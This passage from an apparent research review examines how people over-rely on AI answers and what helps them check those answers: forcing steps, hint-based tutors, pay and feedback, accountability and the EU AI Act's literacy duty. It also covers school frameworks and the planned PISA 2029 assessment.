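Researchers at Microsoft have explored "provocations", short critiques and alternatives placed next to an AI's suggestion. An AI that shortlists job candidates might add that its ranking favours people from large companies and suggest another criterion. Provocations are closer to a specific warning than to a forcing step because users can skip them.

In *AI Watchdog*, a well-timed warning worked at least as well when people didn't have to answer it, which is mildly encouraging for this approach. But if the same model writes the suggestion and the provocation, it may miss the same fact in both, a weakness shared by all help that comes from the AI itself.

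#### Hints and study modes

Hints have the best evidence, though it concerns learning rather than checking. Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor avoided most of the harm to learning that a plain chatbot caused. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, people who chose to ask for hints went on to skip fewer problems than those who asked for answers. Working through problems with hints should also make students better at noticing wrong solutions later, but neither experiment tested that.

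OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all introduced study or learning modes for their chatbots in 2025. Much like the tutors in the experiments, these modes guide students towards an answer with questions and hints. But students choose whether to use them, and a student who gets stuck can turn the mode off or open another chatbot. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students with the tutor could not get the solution by switching modes.

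An optional study mode could reproduce the inequality that Buçinca and colleagues warned about. Students who like to work things out will turn it on and leave it on, and those who want to finish quickly won't. Comparing users with non-users would then make the mode look very effective, even if it had no effect on learning. To measure its effect, researchers would have to offer it to randomly chosen students and include everyone who was offered it in the analysis, even those who switched it off.

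### When the step becomes routine

The experiments on forcing steps were short, so they recorded how people respond to a step that is still new. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, and those by Ghosh and colleagues and by Chen and Gero took about an hour.

People may stop thinking about an added step once they get used to it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less attention to warnings they had seen repeatedly, although varying a warning's appearance slowed the decline. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to LLMs, notes that some studies found that forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many alerts. Coding agents' permission prompts force a decision every time, but in Anthropic's experiment, testers who had seen dozens of them were less likely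 to refuse a dangerous command.

Some of these steps may lose their effect sooner than others. Clicking "Proceed" takes no thought even the first time, and people soon learn to type filler into a compulsory text box. Asking users to answer before they see the AI's reply could stay effective for longer, because each question needs a new answer and any disagreement with the AI gives them real information. But users can also type anything to get to the reply. Researchers could test this by running an answer-first design for several months, planting occasional errors, and recording whether people's first answers get shorter and whether they catch fewer of the errors.

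Using the step less often might help. Buçinca and colleagues propose reserving it for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Based on the figures from their experiment, those are questions the AI has at least a one-in-five chance of getting wrong. A system that is right 95% of the time would therefore show most answers without the step and interrupt users only for the doubtful ones. As with confidence signals, the doubtful answers are hard to identify, because an AI that is confidently wrong would not trigger the step for its worst errors.

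### Whether companies would build it

Chatbot companies have a reason to avoid steps that force users to think, because people use chatbots to save time. Chen and Gero's six obstacles all made a three-minute job slower and more frustrating, and one participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". A user with that complaint can switch to a competitor in seconds, so a company that added such a step would lose customers and might not get credit for the errors it helped them avoid. Anthropic removed steps from Claude Code by replacing most of its permission prompts with an automated check, though it had evidence that the prompts did little good.

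Users don't necessarily dislike forcing steps, however. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the differences in trust and preference were small, and Ghosh and colleagues found no detectable difference in overall workload between people who had a forcing step and people who didn't. Companies might accept a light, rarely used step if it prevented errors that embarrassed them or cost their customers money.

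Some organisations that buy AI tools for other people to use, by contrast, could reasonably accept slower ones. A missed diagnosis harms a hospital as well as the patient, and a school wants its students to learn. These organisations can also require everyone to use the slower tool, which avoids the problem with optional study modes as long as people don't turn to a private chatbot instead. But they would need better evidence than most of these experiments provide. Before adding a 30-second wait to every AI recommendation, a hospital should know how many correct recommendations its doctors will start to reject, as well as how many wrong ones.

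## Incentives, accountability and duties to teach AI literacy

Employers and schools control the software people use, and they also decide what someone gains by being right, who finds out about mistakes and how much time people can spend on each answer. Governments can also require employers to teach their staff about AI. Researchers have tested pay, feedback and accountability in experiments, but these legal duties are new and almost untested.

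### Pay and feedback

In the first two experiments by Shaw and Nave, people earned nothing extra for solving a puzzle. In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they found out immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 got neither pay nor feedback. On all but one puzzle, both groups could consult a chatbot that was wrong about half the time.

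| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with pay and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often, and they also followed right advice slightly more often (p = .033). That combination is rare, since most warnings and forcing steps that made people reject more wrong answers seemed to make them reject more right ones too. People with pay and feedback still followed 57.7% of the wrong advice they saw.

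The last row of the table complicates the result. Pay and feedback raised unaided scores by about 22 points, more than the 15-point rise when the AI was wrong. People were evidently doing better at the puzzles themselves, which could explain much of their improvement with the chatbot. In fact, the chatbot no longer helped them on average. They got 63.3% of the puzzles right with it and 64.2% without it, while the other group did about seven points better with it. (The unaided scores come from a single puzzle per person, so these comparisons are rough.)

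Participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, before any feedback, and averaged 82.2% with the chatbot available and 77.5% without it. Each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, but people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

Everyone who got pay also got feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The money was a fairly weak reason to check. If a one-minute check repairs half of all errors and the AI is wrong half the time, checking earns an average of 5 cents, or $3 an hour, plus a slightly better chance in the lottery. Marcoccia and colleagues' ten-cent penalty didn't stop people with AI from answering questions they should have declined. But in Jones and colleagues' experiment, feedback without any change in pay was enough for people to stop trusting a bad assistant. Feedback may also have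 alerted Shaw and Nave's participants that the obvious answer was often wrong, which would help explain why unaided scores rose. Adding one group with only pay and another with only feedback would separate the two effects.

Shaw and Nave take the errors that remained despite feedback as evidence of surrender, arguing that feedback should have weakened a rule of thumb such as "trust the chatbot". But participants had few chances to learn. The chatbot was available for six puzzles and wrong on about three of them, so someone who opened it half the time would have seen only one or two errors. Comparing the first and last puzzles would show whether people were still learning when the experiment ended.

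### Feedback at work

Few jobs reveal mistakes within seconds. A lawyer may learn from a judge, weeks later, that a citation was invented. Some mistakes are never discovered, and the ones that are can be a biased sample. A recruiter who hires someone on an AI's advice will notice if that person does badly, but will probably never learn how well a rejected candidate would have done. Over time, the recruiter could become too suspicious of the AI.

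Employers could correct for this by having someone carefully redo a sample of finished work, including cases where the worker overruled the AI, and telling the worker the results. However, workers would learn slowly this way if the AI is good. If 5% of its outputs are wrong, a monthly sample of 20 will contain one error on average. Planting known errors among the real work would teach people faster, as long as someone removes them before they do damage.

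Rewards and penalties should cover both accepting bad AI advice and rejecting good advice. Shaw and Nave paid for correct final answers, so participants lost as much by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. A manager who reprimands staff for every AI error they let through, but ignores the hours they spend redoing good AI work, gives them a reason to reject too much.

### Making someone answerable

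Accountability means expecting to justify one's work to somebody. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested its effect on automation bias using a simulated flying task with an automated aid. People who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than people who were not accountable.

This supports holding people responsible for accuracy, but many workers are also held responsible for speed, for example through a daily quota. The people in the flying task could also check the aid's instructions against more reliable information. Someone reading a chatbot's summary of a long report often can't do that without opening the report.

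Organisations that worry about AI errors often name a human reviewer, but this does little if the reviewer lacks the time, skill or authority to disagree. Suppose an insurance worker has to approve 200 AI-drafted decisions in a seven-hour day. That allows about two minutes for each, but a proper check takes ten, so the worker can check only 42 of them, or 21%. Suppose also that a check finds half of the errors, and that the worker's manager upholds half of the objections. If the worker picks cases at random, the share of errors stopped is

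0.21 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 5%

If one draft in 20 is wrong, there are ten errors a day, and the worker stops about one every two days. Stricter accountability might make the worker try harder, but it wouldn't give them more time or make the manager listen. Halving the number of cases would double the share of errors stopped. The worker could also stop more errors by picking out the doubtful cases, which again takes skill.

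Earlier experiments support parts of this. People in the 1993 flight simulator study caught failures well when monitoring was their only job. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even though they had the authority to refuse it.

Adding reviewers can also leave everyone assuming that somebody else has checked. One worker in Lee and colleagues' survey left the checking to coworkers, which fails if the coworkers assume that the writer has already done it.

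European law covers some of these conditions for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act will require organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Cabral, 2025). Time is not on the list, though "support" could perhaps include it. Cabral adds that these overseers need far more specialised knowledge of the system than other staff do.

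### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the same Act covers far more people. It applies to organisations that provide AI systems and to "deployers", which use them. The definition of a deployer, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 4 therefore covers a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts, but not someone who uses one to plan a holiday.

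Article 4 of the EU AI Act took effect in February 2025 and required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a weaker duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know, how they will use the AI and whom it will affect. They do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

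The regulation gives two main reasons for the change: a strict duty would not suit every organisation, and it would burden smaller firms in particular. The European Commission argued that deleting the article instead would diminish the role of AI literacy in the Act. The Commission also thought the duty would be difficult to specify in more detail.

Article 4 therefore doesn't require a particular level of knowledge, a number of training hours, or proof that staff can catch an AI's mistakes. A firm might comply with a slide show about how LLMs predict words. Before the amendment, the European Commission advised that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. It is unclear how far that advice applies to the weaker duty. The Commission now has to publish practical examples of how to comply, which should help.

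The weaker wording probably matters less than it might seem, because nobody had an agreed way to tell whether a worker's AI literacy was sufficient. Firms under pressure to prove that it was could easily have used self-rating questionnaires, which are a very poor measure of knowledge. But the weaker wording also gives employers less reason to find out whether their training works.

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) concludes that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 of the EU AI Act calls for. It notes that employers mostly train people to be productive with AI, while the law concerns whether people understand how AI fails. Training providers can also sell courses without testing whether anyone learned anything. On measurement, the brief relies on Lintner's 2024 review and so misses newer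 tests such as AICOS, though AICOS doesn't measure whether people check AI outputs at work either.

Velasco and colleagues propose three levels of training, each building on the one before:

| Level | Who needs it | What they learn | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Everyone, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, common risks | Record of awareness training or similar |
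| Operational | People whose job requires AI | How their systems fail, how to verify outputs, when to escalate a problem | Training records, plus written reasons for the choice of training |
| Oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to spot malfunctions and bias, when to override the system | Documented assessment of competence, at least once a year |

Matching training to people's work makes sense, but only the top level requires proof of competence. An analyst who relies on a chatbot all day would normally belong to the middle level, where a record of attending a course could be enough. The experiments on overreliance suggest that such people should also have to show that they check outputs. A simple test could present ten outputs from the system they use, some right and some wrong, and count how many wrong ones they accept and how many right ones they reject.

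Velasco and colleagues advise against certificates until there is a validated way to measure learning, because certificates would encourage box-ticking. According to their brief, Britain already gives a government-backed digital badge to people who complete free, short AI courses, and the wider training programme aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030. The government checks the courses against a national benchmark for AI skills, but a badge for completing a course doesn't prove that its holder checks AI outputs. In the United States, an executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but doesn't require employers to take part.

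### A framework for schools

China has gone further than most countries in making AI lessons compulsory. In 2025, its Ministry of Education told primary and secondary schools to teach AI, and Velasco and colleagues report that about 1.8 million pupils enrolled in Beijing alone. Enrolment figures don't measure what those pupils learned about judging AI answers.

The European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have tried to define what pupils should learn about AI. Their framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026), covers engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. It has 19 competences, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a European Union website. One is "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected", which is close to appropriate reliance. None of Long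 and Magerko's 17 competences from 2020 covered this decision.

The framework describes three levels of the competence and gives a classroom exercise for each. At the basic level, pupils compare an AI's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher showed them. At the intermediate level, they plan a tourist's visit to their hometown and check AI restaurant recommendations against other sources. Advanced pupils use historical sources to check several AI accounts of an event and argue for the one they would include in a report.

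These exercises all give pupils something outside the AI to check its answers against. They also let pupils conclude that the AI was right, if teachers include good answers as well as bad ones. But pupils who are told to look for mistakes know that the lesson is about checking. Teachers would learn more by occasionally including a wrong AI answer in an ordinary geography lesson, without mentioning checking.

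The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* presents the framework as a common reference for teachers, school leaders and policymakers. Schools do not have to follow it. The final version came out in June 2026, so schools have had barely a term to use it, and it is too early to know whether it makes pupils more likely to check AI outputs.

### An international test in 2029

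The OECD also plans to test these skills in PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds. ACER, an Australian research organisation, will run the 2029 round in more than 90 countries and economies. Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the round's media and AI literacy assessment in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*. The assessment covers using digital tools, analysing and evaluating content, taking part online, creating content, and acting ethically and responsibly. They recommend spending a quarter of the test time on analysing and evaluating content.

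Students will answer some short questions, including multiple-choice ones, and do longer tasks in a simulated digital environment. In the draft's example, a student receives instructions in a chat tool, reads a news page, and can open new tabs and search for other sources. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want these tasks because students' answers to short, abstract questions may not match what they would actually do. The longer tasks could avoid a weakness of GLAT, because students would have to find and read another source instead of just selecting an answer that says they would.

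The results could still reveal fairly little about how students judge AI answers. The quarter of the test on evaluation also has to cover advertisements, photographs and news, and in one proposed task students decide whether an image was made by AI. A student could be good at spotting AI-generated images and still believe everything a chatbot writes, and a single score for media and AI literacy would not show the difference.

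The draft describes competent students as approaching content with "a healthy dose of skepticism", but scoring them on a test of mostly false claims would reward those who reject everything. Some of the proposed tasks could avoid this. In one, students decide whether they have good reason to question information or can safely accept it. In another, they might have to separate accurate chatbot outputs from wrong or manipulative ones. If PISA reported separately how often students accepted each kind, it could provide the first large international comparison of overreliance and underreliance. The OECD will revise the draft after trials, so it has time to add this.

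Governments pay close attention to PISA rankings, so the test could also change what schools teach before researchers agree on what AI literacy is. The draft describes the field as relatively new. PISA's influence could be useful if the long tasks carry enough marks, because schools preparing for them would have to give students practice in looking things up. If most of the marks come from short questions, schools could prepare students with definitions and quizzes instead.
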